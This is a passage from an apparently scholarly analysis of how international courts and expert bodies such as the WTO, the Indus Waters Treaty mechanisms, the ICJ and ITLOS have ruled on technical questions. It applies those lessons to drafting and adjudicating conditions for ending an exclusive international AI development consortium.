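Independent experts would be harder to find in an AI case. The people who best understand the consortium's systems would have built or tested them, and a court that appointed them as neutral experts would repeat the panel's error. They could still give evidence about what they had done. But because of the consortium's exclusivity, few people outside it would have worked with a comparable system. The treaty would therefore need to provide for independent evaluators to be trained, and given access to the systems, years before any dispute.

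### Coherent reasoning and respectable science

The Appellate Body also objected to how the panel had used its experts. The panel had compared their answers with the EC's risk assessment and sided with the majority, or with whichever opinion it found most thorough, so it had in effect made its own assessment. The Appellate Body held that a panel should decide only whether a government's assessment is supported by "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether it is correct.

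To apply this standard, a panel identifies the science that the government relied on and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science can be a minority view. The panel then asks whether the government reasoned coherently from that evidence, and whether the conclusions are strong enough to justify the rule. Experts can help at every stage, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions as the government.

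*Administrative law tools and the mood of the Appellate Body decision* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2008) compares the decision to a 1951 opinion by the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who thought that a standard for reviewing an agency conveys a "mood" rather than rigid rules. The blog describes the new mood as more deferential. That seems right, because nobody can measure how coherent an argument is or how respectable a study is. But governments can still fail the test. Australia lost a 2010 case about its restrictions on New Zealand apples, largely because its risk assessors had not adequately explained the judgements behind their estimates.

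The standard reached the ICJ through Japan's counsel in *Whaling*, who used the Appellate Body's phrase almost word for word in his late concession on the standard of review. The ICJ quoted him in its judgment. The Court's own test kept the idea of reasonableness but left out the requirement of respectable science. It also had no equivalent of the WTO's consultation with independent scientists. These omissions did little harm in *Whaling* because most of the faults lay in Japan's reasoning, but a programme with coherent reasoning and poor data might have passed.

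Applied to AI, the standard could also work against caution. In the hormones dispute, deference favoured a government that wanted to be more cautious than the international standard. A certifying body could use the same deference to defend ending the monopoly on the grounds that a respectable minority of scientists thought frontier AI could be controlled. The drafters would have to add a rule if they wanted doubt to count in favour of caution.

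### The Indus Waters Treaty and the Baglihar dam

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, brokered by the World Bank, in 1960. It allocates the three eastern rivers of the Indus system to India and most of the water of the three western rivers to Pakistan. The treaty allows India to build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they enter Pakistan, but limits their design. Pakistan worries that large reservoirs or low gates would let India hold back water or release it at will.

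The treaty has three tiers for settling disagreements, which the Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) sets out:

- **The Permanent Indus Commission** has one commissioner from each country. Every question goes there first.
- **A neutral expert**, who must be a highly qualified engineer, can decide any of 23 listed technical questions if the commissioners disagree and one of them asks for an expert. The decision is final and binding.
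- **A court of arbitration** handles other disputes. It can interpret the treaty generally, find a breach, order compensation and impose interim measures, none of which the expert can do.

A full court of arbitration under the Indus Waters Treaty has seven members. The treaty reserves one seat for an engineer, who has a vote and therefore more power than an ICJ assessor, who would not. Howard Wheater, Argentina's hydrologist in *Pulp Mills*, sat on the first such court with Bruno Simma, who had dissented jointly with Awn Al-Khasawneh in that case. Al-Khasawneh sits on the current court with the hydrologist Wouter Buytaert.

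The first neutral expert was Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. Pakistan had objected to India's design for the Baglihar plant on the Chenab River, and the World Bank appointed Lafitte in May 2005. He ruled on six points in February 2007.

| Feature | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Peak flood used to design the dam | 16,500 cubic metres a second | Accepted |
| Spillway, which releases flood water | With gates | Accepted |
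| Level of the lower spillway outlets | 808 metres above sea level | Accepted, but preferably 8 metres lower |
| Height of the dam above the full reservoir (freeboard) | 4.5 metres | 3 metres |
| Water stored temporarily to generate power (pondage) | 37.7 million cubic metres | 32.56 million cubic metres |
| Level of the intake for the turbines | 818 metres above sea level | 821 metres above sea level |

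India kept its gates but had to change the last three features. Lafitte also rejected Pakistan's figure for pondage, so he did more than choose between the parties. To decide whether the spillway needed gates, he analysed 13,000 existing spillways and found that 89 per cent of those built for floods of more than 14,000 cubic metres a second had gates. Lawyers would probably not have thought of that check or known how to carry it out.

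The dam ruling is a good example of a binding technical decision, but dams are unusually well suited to one because engineers had already built thousands of them and the treaty listed the design criteria. An expert asked whether a frontier AI system was under reliable control would have no comparable set of past systems to draw on.

Lafitte's ruling also required him to interpret the treaty, which his engineering knowledge could not help him do. He concluded that India should lower the Baglihar reservoir each year, below the level normally kept in reserve (dead storage), to prevent sediment from building up. He regarded this as necessary maintenance, but Pakistan considered such drawdowns a threat to its control over the river's flow. Pakistan later complained that it had never referred the question to him or had a chance to argue it.

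### Kishenganga: when a technical answer becomes a legal question

In 2010 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration over another Indian plant, Kishenganga. It wanted the court to decide whether India could divert water from one tributary of the Jhelum to another, and whether India could lower a reservoir below dead storage when there was no unforeseen emergency.

The court allowed the diversion in 2013 but ruled against India on drawdowns, holding that a build-up of sediment is not an unforeseen emergency. India argued that Lafitte had effectively settled the point. The court answered that his decision bound the two countries only for Baglihar, while its own ruling covered the general question. It exempted plants already in operation, so Baglihar could still use drawdowns as Lafitte had decided, but later plants could not.

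This court also had to set a figure, and it ordered India to release at least 9 cubic metres of water a second below the dam, or the river's whole flow when there was less than that. Either country could ask the court to reconsider the figure seven years after the diversion began, which is more flexible than the ICJ's rule on revising judgments. An AI ruling could likewise set a fixed date for reviewing whether the evidence still supported it.

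### Ratle and the two proceedings

The two countries still disagreed about other parts of the Kishenganga design and had a similar dispute over Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration. About six weeks later, India asked for a neutral expert on the same two plants.

India argued that these were technical differences and had to go to an expert first. In 2009 Pakistan's own commissioner had written that three of the questions about Kishenganga were technical and within a neutral expert's jurisdiction, which gave India's argument some support. But Pakistan had a reason to prefer a court, because an expert's interpretation of the treaty would apply only to the plant he was examining, and Pakistan counted 201 Indian plants built, under construction or planned on the western rivers.

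The treaty did not clearly settle whether a question goes to the expert or to a court. A question on the expert's list can still go to a court if neither commissioner has asked for an expert, so the choice depends partly on who acts first. Because the expert decides whether a question is on the list and the court decides whether it has jurisdiction, both can accept the same disagreement.

The World Bank responded to the two requests by suspending both appointments in December 2016, and did not resume the process until March 2022. India opened the Kishenganga plant in the meantime. In October 2022 the Bank appointed a French engineer, Michel Lino, as neutral expert, and the court also began work. The court offered to co-ordinate the two proceedings, but India and Lino both declined. Both the court and Lino found that they had jurisdiction, the court in July 2023 and Lino in January 2025.

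A workable division emerged, in which the court has mostly explained what the treaty requires of any plant and Lino has to decide whether these two designs comply. In May 2026, for example, the court ruled that India must calculate maximum pondage using "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projections of a plant's capacity and output, and may not inflate them to justify a bigger reservoir, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). The Permanent Court of Arbitration, in The Hague, provides administrative support for both proceedings but does not decide them. The court's standard resembles the *Whaling* test, but here an engineer will apply it to the figures.

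Construction at Ratle showed why the expert needed help from the court. Pakistan asked Lino to make India promise not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until after a planned site visit. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), he replied in April 2025 that he had no power to do so. He warned that India might have to alter the spillway and intakes if it finished them before his decision. In December 2025 he also refused to rule on the spillway and other features before pondage, because the parts of the design depended on one another and a rushed partial decision might miss something.

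### Where the Indus proceedings stand in 2026

On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was placing the treaty "in abeyance". It had never taken part in the current court's proceedings, and now it also withdrew from the neutral expert's, which it had started. Lino refused to suspend the case, reasoning that one party could otherwise decide alone when the case stopped and restarted. He held a five-day meeting in November 2025 with only Pakistan present. By the end of July 2026 he had held another meeting and adopted terms for a modelling exercise, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026).

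On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration ruled that the treaty remains binding and that neither country may suspend or end it alone. The court also required India to give notice of changes to Ratle's construction schedule (Ziegler, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*, 2026). It barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's decision (La Nación, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water sharing treaty with Pakistan*, 2026). Lino had planned to decide in January 2027, but the decision is now expected in July 2027.

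India rejected the ruling. Its foreign ministry called the court "illegally constituted" and said that the treaty remained in abeyance, ThePrint reported. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) describes the ministry taking the same position at a briefing on 22 September. India says it will not resume the treaty until Pakistan ends its support for cross-border terrorism "credibly and irrevocably". The court considers the treaty in force, but India does not accept that it must comply. Pakistan has paid almost $6 million to cover both sides' share of the arbitration, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *Pakistan spends nearly $6 million on Indus waters case against India*.

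The design of the expert procedure explains only part of this. India suspended the treaty over terrorism, and better rules about spillways would not have prevented that. But the delay of more than five years before the appointments followed directly from the gap between the two procedures. An AI treaty with both a technical expert and a court would need to name one body to decide which questions go to each, set a deadline for it, and specify who can preserve the status quo until that body decides.

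### Experts with narrower tasks

In three other cases, the experts' findings were not binding. In *Land Reclamation*, Malaysia complained that Singapore's work to extend its coastline was harming the strait between them. In October 2003 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, declined to stop all the work. It ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects for up to a year and propose remedies. The governments jointly appointed four experts. After the experts reported, Singapore agreed to change part of its design, and the two countries settled in 2005, before any tribunal had ruled on who was right.

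It probably helped that the experts were asked what could be done about the harm, and that both governments had chosen them. A similar group could test an AI consortium's systems while a case was pending. But Singapore could alter a shoreline and still keep its land, while it is less obvious what compromise would satisfy both a state that wanted the consortium's monopoly ended and one that thought ending it was dangerous.

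*Iron Rhine*, also from 2005, reversed the order. Belgium wanted to reopen an old railway to Germany through the Netherlands, and the two countries disagreed over who should pay, including for a tunnel under a nature reserve. The arbitrators first ruled on each country's rights and the principles for sharing costs. They then recommended that a committee of independent experts calculate the project's costs and its financial benefits to the Netherlands, noting that they could not themselves investigate which environmental measures would be enough. The tribunal thus avoided calculations it was poorly equipped to make, but left the practical dispute unsettled. The governments obtained an expert report, but two decades later freight trains were still not running the whole route.

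The expert had a much smaller role in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), a dispute over a sea boundary. The tribunal appointed a hydrographer, David Gray, who checked the position of an old marker on the riverbank and helped to calculate the boundary's co-ordinates, work similar to that of the ICJ's expert in *Gulf of Maine*. The arbitrators made every legal decision themselves. Both states accepted the boundary.

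The procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Who finds the facts? | Who decides the law? | Does the expert's finding bind? | How did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | The panel, advised by individual scientists | The panel, then the Appellate Body until 2019 | No | Used routinely, but the 2008 findings fell partly because two experts lacked independence |
| Indus neutral expert | The engineer | The engineer, for the plant in question only | Yes | Settled Baglihar; Ratle is still pending and India has withdrawn |
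| Indus court of arbitration | The court, whose members include technical specialists | The court | The court's award binds | Decided Kishenganga; India rejects the current court |
| *Land Reclamation* | Four experts appointed jointly | Nobody, because the parties settled | No | Helped to produce a settlement |
| *Iron Rhine* | A committee recommended by the tribunal | The tribunal, before the committee began | No | Settled the legal principles, but the railway did not reopen to through freight |
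| *Guyana v. Suriname* | The tribunal, with a hydrographer for measurements | The tribunal | No, unless the tribunal adopts it | Held, on a narrow task |

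## Rulings on whether a technical condition has been met

A treaty that ends a monopoly once a technical condition is met makes a legal right depend on a technical fact. International judges have decided several disputes of this kind. Hungary claimed that it could leave a dam treaty because the dams endangered the Danube. Mauritius and Nicaragua claimed areas of seabed based on the shape of the ocean floor. None of the three got what it asked for, and the judges did not decide whose science was right in any of these cases.

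### The Danube dams and the plea of necessity

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube. The main power station, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia, was to store water in a reservoir and release it twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked. A second dam downstream, at Nagymaros in Hungary, would even out the surges.

Opposition grew in Hungary, and in 1989 its government suspended and then abandoned the work at Nagymaros. It also stopped work on the dam that was to divert the river to Gabčíkovo, where construction was far advanced. Czechoslovakia responded by building a substitute dam, known as Variant C, entirely on its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. That October Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into its canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split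 up, and Hungary and Slovakia took it to the ICJ by special agreement.

Hungary and Slovakia both filed many scientific studies. Scientists, including Howard Wheater for Hungary, addressed the Court in 1997 as members of the legal teams. The judges also spent four days on the Danube, where representatives of each government gave them technical explanations.

In the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), Hungary first had to justify stopping work on the project in 1989. It pleaded necessity, a defence for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to avert a serious danger. The judges set out five conditions for this defence, and Hungary had to meet all of them.

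| Condition | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The state was protecting an essential interest | Yes, the natural environment of the region qualified |
| A "grave and imminent peril" threatened that interest | Not sufficiently established in 1989 |
| Breaking the obligation was the only means of protection | No, Hungary had other means |
| The breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state | Not decided |
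| The state had not contributed to the situation | Hungary had helped to bring it about |

The second condition weakened Hungary's case the most. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that nobody knew enough about the environmental risks. It considered the risk of building the system as planned unacceptable, but said that harm was not certain. The Court held that such uncertainties, however serious, could not by themselves establish a peril, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible one was not enough.

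The Court accepted that a peril may count as imminent even if it lies far in the future, provided that its arrival is already "certain and inevitable". The uncertainty of the harm was therefore a bigger problem for Hungary than its distance in time. Near-certainty is very hard to establish for ecological harm. The Academy's committee thought that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished, so Hungary could have obtained the evidence it needed only by completing the part of the project it feared.

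On the third condition, the judges considered Hungary's argument that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Court answered that dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed before 1980. It said Hungary could also have added gravel below the dam or purified river water for the city, and that the higher cost of these measures made no difference.

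The Court said that it had studied the scientific material carefully but did not need to decide which side's view was "scientifically better founded". This is mostly true, because Hungary's own documents admitted the uncertainty and both governments agreed that river water could be purified. But the judges still made some technical findings of their own. Their suggestion about gravel, for example, was an engineering judgement for which they cited no expert.

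Yusuf later argued that the Court needed no experts in this case, but he relied on only the last of the Court's reasons, that Hungary had itself contributed to the situation. Hungary had asked for the work to go faster in February 1989, three months before suspending it, and the judges counted this request against Hungary. They had already found the peril unproven.

### Why the dam treaty survived

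Even a successful plea of necessity would not have ended the treaty. The Court held that necessity only excuses a state for not performing its obligations. The treaty may have no effect while the danger lasts, but the state must comply again afterwards. To end the treaty, Hungary needed a ground in the law of treaties, most of which is codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

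Under Article 54 of that convention, a treaty ordinarily ends either as its own provisions specify or, at any time, by consent of all the parties. An end condition in an AI treaty would be one of those provisions. The 1977 treaty had no clause on termination, and Czechoslovakia did not consent. Hungary therefore turned to the exceptional grounds in Articles 60 to 62, which the Court treated as largely reflecting customary law (rules that bind states through general practice).

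Under Article 60, a state may end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach. Hungary pointed to Variant C, but the Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992, after Hungary had given notice in May, and that building the works beforehand was lawful preparation. Article 61 allows termination when something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared. The Court found that the parties could still arrange joint operation of the dams by negotiation. If joint operation had become impossible, the original cause was Hungary's failure to do its share of the work, and a state cannot rely on an impossibility it created.

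Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is the ground closest to an argument from scientific progress. It has four requirements:

1. Circumstances have changed fundamentally since the states concluded the treaty.
2. The parties did not foresee the change.
3. The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
4. The change radically transforms the obligations that remain to be performed.

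A state cannot use the article if its own breach caused the change, or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

Hungary listed four changes since 1977: the end of communism, the project's weaker economic prospects, better knowledge of the environment and new environmental law. The judges did not think the political system of 1977 had been an essential basis for a treaty about electricity, floods and shipping. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. The Court held that the new developments in environmental knowledge were not "completely unforeseen". The treaty already required both states to protect water quality and nature, in terms general enough to take account of later discoveries.

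The more clearly a treaty's drafters anticipate new scientific knowledge, the harder it becomes for a member to claim later that it was unforeseen. A state that missed the treaty's own end condition would therefore probably get little help from Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

The Court held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary had not ended the treaty. It added that both states had broken the treaty, but that their breaches had not ended it either. Hungary nevertheless achieved part of its aim, because the Court saw no point in building Nagymaros when neither government still wanted to generate power in twice-daily surges. The Court also declined to have Variant C demolished, since the plant had been running for almost five years. It told the two states to negotiate a joint arrangement for the existing works, using current environmental standards.

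The judges tested Hungary's excuse against what people knew in 1989, but wanted the future operation of the dams to reflect the science of 1997. A treaty with a technical condition should state which date's evidence counts, because the evidence can improve a great deal during a long case.

### Mauritius and the shape of the seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets a much more detailed technical condition. It gives every coastal state rights over the continental shelf, meaning the seabed and what lies under it, up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The state has rights further out only where the "natural prolongation" of its land under the sea, which does not include the deep ocean floor, continues beyond that distance.

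Article 76 of the convention explains how to find the outer edge. Surveyors first locate the foot of the continental slope, which is normally the point at its base where the gradient changes most. The state can then draw its limit in either of two ways:

- up to 60 nautical miles from the foot of the slope
- through points where the layer of sedimentary rock is at least 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the slope

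At a point 100 nautical miles from the foot, for example, the second method requires sediment 1 nautical mile (about 1.85 kilometres) thick. The limit must also lie either within 350 nautical miles of the coast or within 100 nautical miles of the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep. For submarine ridges, the 350-mile cap always applies.

A specialist body, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, examines each state's data and makes recommendations. Limits that a state bases on those recommendations are final and binding. The seabed beyond all national limits, called the Area, is the common heritage of mankind, so a state that claims too much takes something from every other state.

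Mauritius and the Maldives both claimed seabed beyond 200 nautical miles in the Indian Ocean, north of the Chagos Archipelago. They took their boundary dispute to a nine-member special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The chamber unanimously held that it had jurisdiction to draw a boundary beyond 200 nautical miles, according to an information note by DEHUKAM (2023), a Turkish research centre on maritime law, but it declined to draw one.

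Mauritius based its whole claim on a single foot-of-slope point, and said that the Maldives used the same one. The parties disputed whether that point belonged to the natural prolongation of Mauritius's land. A deep depression, the Chagos Trough, lay in the way. Mauritius proposed three routes to the point, each at a different stage of the case.

| Route to the foot of the slope | The Maldives' objection | The chamber's answer |
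|---|---|---|
| North along the underwater ridge that both countries sit on | It crosses seabed that undisputedly belongs to the Maldives | Legally impermissible |
| Across the trough by the Gardiner Seamounts, a group of underwater mountains | It runs over deep ocean floor, and Mauritius lacks measured depths there | Significant uncertainty |
| Across the trough further north, by an "elevated saddle" | The saddle does not exist, and the seabed there is flat and almost 5,000 metres deep | Significant uncertainty |

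The judges could reject the first route without considering geology, because they read Article 76 as requiring a state to trace the prolongation of its own land. They could not decide on the other two routes from the formulas alone, because Article 76 gives exact numbers for sediment thickness and distance but none for deciding whether a raised stretch of seabed connects two sides of a trough.

In ITLOS's *Delimitation of the maritime boundary in the Indian Ocean (Mauritius/Maldives)* (2023), the chamber held that it would not draw a boundary if there was "significant uncertainty" about whether a state had any rights in the area. The phrase came from a 2012 case between Bangladesh and Myanmar, in which the tribunal drew a boundary without waiting for the seabed commission because nobody disputed that thick sediment covered almost the whole floor of the Bay of Bengal.

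The chamber justified this standard as a way to reduce the risk that the commission would later contradict the judgment, and to protect the international community's interest in the Area. Because of that interest, it said that even the Maldives would have had to prove its rights, although Mauritius did not contest them. Otherwise, two neighbours could agree to divide seabed that belonged to neither.

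The ILA Reporter, an Australian international law blog, called the judgment "largely uncontroversial". The chamber's caution is easy to defend where a scientific body has been given the task and other states' interests are at stake. But the reasoning on the second and third routes is thin. The chamber summarised what each side said, noted their "fundamental disagreement" on scientific and technical issues, and concluded that there was significant uncertainty. It did not say which gap in the data was decisive. If disagreement counts towards uncertainty, a state that wants to block a claim has a reason to dispute as much of the science as possible.

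The seabed commission could not resolve the matter either, because its rules allowed it to consider each state's submission only if the other consented, and neither had. The chamber encouraged both states to consent, as the Maldives had suggested at the hearings. Until they did, neither could obtain final limits for its shelf.

### Heidar's case for an expert

In August 2022, two months before the hearings, the chamber had asked both governments whether it should obtain an expert opinion. Mauritius welcomed the idea. The Maldives objected that an expert would relieve Mauritius of its burden of proof and intrude on the commission's work. The chamber decided, without giving reasons, that an opinion would not be "appropriate".

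*Declaration of Judge Heidar* supports the result and the standard of significant uncertainty. Heidar considers the standard essential because, under the convention, a tribunal's judgment is final and so are the limits a state sets based on the commission's recommendations. If the two conflicted, the state would face incompatible obligations.

But Heidar thought the chamber should have appointed experts to assess only the data that the two states had already submitted, and to report whether it established their rights beyond significant uncertainty. That answers the Maldives' objection about the burden of proof, since the experts would not have gathered new evidence for Mauritius. Heidar thought they would have given the chamber's conclusions a firmer scientific basis, but he did not claim that they would have changed the outcome.

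Heidar is right about this. A neutral geologist could have told the judges whether specialists would find the data inconclusive or whether one side was wrong, which the judges could not tell from the pleadings. Heidar also noted that the tribunal had never used its power to obtain an expert opinion. Article 289 of the convention, which lets a court choose scientists for a role like that of the ICJ's assessors, was also untested.

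### Nicaragua v. Colombia: the law makes the science unnecessary

Less than three months later, the ICJ decided a similar claim without considering the seabed. Nicaragua argued that its continental shelf in the Caribbean extended beyond 200 nautical miles and into the area within 200 nautical miles of Colombia's mainland. Nicaragua had begun the case in 2013, and both sides had prepared technical arguments about the geology.

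In October 2022 the International Court of Justice told Nicaragua and Colombia to argue two questions of law first. One was whether a state's continental shelf, where it extends more than 200 nautical miles from that state's coast, may reach within 200 nautical miles of another state's coast. The other was which legal criteria determine how far such a shelf extends. Colombia is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so customary law governed both questions.

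In July 2023 the Court answered no to the first question, by thirteen votes to four. Nicaragua's claim therefore failed regardless of the seabed's physical features, and the Court did not need to answer the second question. The judges relied heavily on the practice of other states, most of which had not claimed extended shelf within 200 nautical miles of a neighbour. Critics, including dissenting judges, replied that states may refrain from such claims for practical reasons, such as avoiding a dispute that would stop the seabed commission from considering their submissions.

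Deciding the legal question first was efficient only because the answer went against Nicaragua. If the Court had ruled for Nicaragua on that question, it would have faced the same kind of geological dispute as the ITLOS chamber, after ten years of litigation. The method works when a legal rule can defeat the claim whatever the facts are. There may be no such rule when a treaty condition consists entirely of a technical finding.

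### Who bears the doubt

In the Danube and Mauritius cases, scientific doubt left the existing legal position in place. The dam treaty remained in force, and Mauritius obtained no boundary beyond 200 nautical miles. Judges do not always favour caution. In the Danube case, the existing position was a treaty to build dams, so doubt about the environmental harm counted against Hungary, which urged caution to prevent that harm.

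When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on what the treaty requires to be proved. Suppose experts cannot tell whether a banned technology is safe. If the ban lasts "until the parties establish that the technology is safe", it continues. If it lasts "for ten years, unless the parties establish that the technology is still dangerous", it ends after ten years. The first clause puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban, and the second puts it on those who want to keep it.

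A promise to review the science does not change this. When the International Whaling Commission adopted its moratorium in 1982, it promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. But setting a limit above zero requires a three-quarters majority. Without one, the zero limits stay in place, and they still apply today. If the moratorium had been written to expire in 1990 unless three-quarters of the members renewed it, the whaling states would have needed only a blocking minority to end it.

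A default can also lose some of its practical effect while a dispute continues. The 1977 treaty was still in force when the Court ruled, but by then one dam had been replaced and another had become pointless. Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully in diverting the Danube, but the dam it used to do so stayed in place. Drafters who want a default to hold during a long scientific dispute need to restrict what each side may build in the meantime.

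## Which conditions for ending AI exclusivity a court could judge

People who propose an AI monopoly have written much more about starting it than about ending it. An early proposal for an exclusive consortium has no end condition, and later drafts mostly leave the decision to governments or a technical agency. A court could easily confirm that an agreed date had passed, but it would struggle to decide whether AI development had become safe enough, because scientists do not agree on how to measure its safety.

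### What the proposals say about the end

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Member states would ban everyone outside the institution from using more than a set amount of computation to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The proposed limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

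The consortium would first build provably safe systems about as capable as existing ones, then slowly move on to more capable ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Meeting these conditions would let the consortium build more powerful systems, but would not let anyone else start. The proposal has no clause ending exclusivity, and it gives courts no role. The limit on outsiders would become stricter over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computation.

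*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty with an end condition. An international agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that "they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in most or all fields). "They" seems to mean the agency. On that reading, the agency could meet the condition while every other developer remained dangerous, and a judge would have to decide whether the drafters had intended this. The draft does not name a court, and states in dispute are to negotiate or choose another peaceful means.

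Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop large training runs everywhere, with no consortium to begin with. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a strong research field in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with years of success at solving such problems
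- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

The last condition could create a monopoly. If governments lifted the ban only for the new project, that project would become the exclusive consortium.

These suggestions come from the explanation of the plan. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, must agree on any amendment. Either government could therefore keep the restrictions in place whatever the evidence showed. Disputes also go to the Council, and the draft gives courts no role. It mentions the ICJ only in a note on the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of its models.

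*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, comes closer to setting an end date. Its draft treaty has nine founding countries, led by the United States. Members ban frontier training outside their joint project, but only as an interim arrangement. They must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived, though its finding would affect the deadline only if AGI arrived before 2040. The clause does not say whether exclusivity continues if members miss the deadline.

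In a separate note, Forethought observes that such proposals generally restrict all frontier development to the joint project, although some AI capabilities help reduce risk. A condition for ending exclusivity could therefore let outsiders develop those capabilities first and leave the rest of the monopoly in place.

A few proposals mention courts or judges. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory, and lists "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" among the institutions that states could create. That mechanism might hear a dispute about an end condition. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* suggests that the ICJ could authorise the monitoring and enforcement of AI rules. That is a much larger task than judging an end condition, and the Court's Statute does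 not provide for it.

Proposals more often leave such judgments to technical bodies than to courts. Under the treaty described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, for example, AI development would pause if AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable.

### Finke's survey of how treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty achieves its goal. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

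Judges asked to apply an end condition would therefore have few examples to follow. Finke's sample is small, and treaties on other subjects may contain criteria for recognising success. But the sample includes the arms-control treaties that drafters of AI agreements most often copy, and those treaties lack such criteria.

Finke graded possible conditions by accuracy and verifiability, among other qualities. An accurate condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when developers or governments try to manipulate it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met.

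| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High |
| Withdrawal because of extraordinary events | Low | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope) | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgement, and they apply to a limit on computation for all developers, not to a consortium's monopoly. The general pattern probably holds for a monopoly too, because a date is easy to verify but is weak evidence of safety. The "medium" grade for verifying preparedness looks generous, however, because that category includes mathematical proofs, tests of resistance to misuse and the opinion of an expert council, which would be very different kinds of evidence in court.

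Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality, respect for national sovereignty second, and verifiability third. Governments negotiating a treaty may well agree, but verifiability matters more if a court is to apply the condition, because judges can only rule on evidence that the parties can produce and test.

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The conditions would need the states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. The organisation would later decide whether the conditions had been met, which would make it a certifying body.

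This gives researchers time to learn what a good condition looks like, but it also favours states that want the limits gone. An extension needs agreement too, so the limits would presumably lapse if the states agreed on nothing. Such a state could therefore reject every proposal and wait. Drafters could prevent this by keeping the limits in force until the states accepted a set of conditions, but then a state that liked the limits could preserve them by refusing to agree.

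### Five things a condition might ask judges to find

Finke's categories describe which conditions for ending exclusivity negotiators might choose. Sorting the conditions by what judges would have to find is more useful for a court.

| The condition depends on | Invented example | What judges would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| A date or a vote | Exclusivity ends in 2040 unless two-thirds of members extend it | Whether the members voted, and under the right rules |
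| A procedure | Exclusivity ends when every member has filed an emergency plan and an inspector has approved it | Whether each step took place |
| A measured threshold | Exclusivity ends when a system scores above 95 per cent on a named safety test | What the score was, and whether the test followed the rules |
| Expert consensus | Exclusivity ends when experts agree that control methods work | Who counts as an expert, and how much disagreement is too much |
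| A judgement of safety | Exclusivity ends when wider development is safe enough | How large the risk is, and how much risk is acceptable |

Judges could handle the first two without understanding how an AI system works, though they might still face hard legal questions, such as whether a state that had stopped paying its contributions could vote. But a date can arrive, or a member can file a plan, while the technology remains dangerous.

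A mathematical proof of safety would fall between a procedure and a measurement. Finke describes a research programme that aims to extract the algorithms from an AI model and prove that they meet stated safety requirements. A computer could check such a proof, so judges could accept the result with little help. The parties would then argue about whether the requirements covered everything the treaty meant by "safe". This dispute is unlikely to arise soon, because many AI developers think provably safe AI is unachievable.

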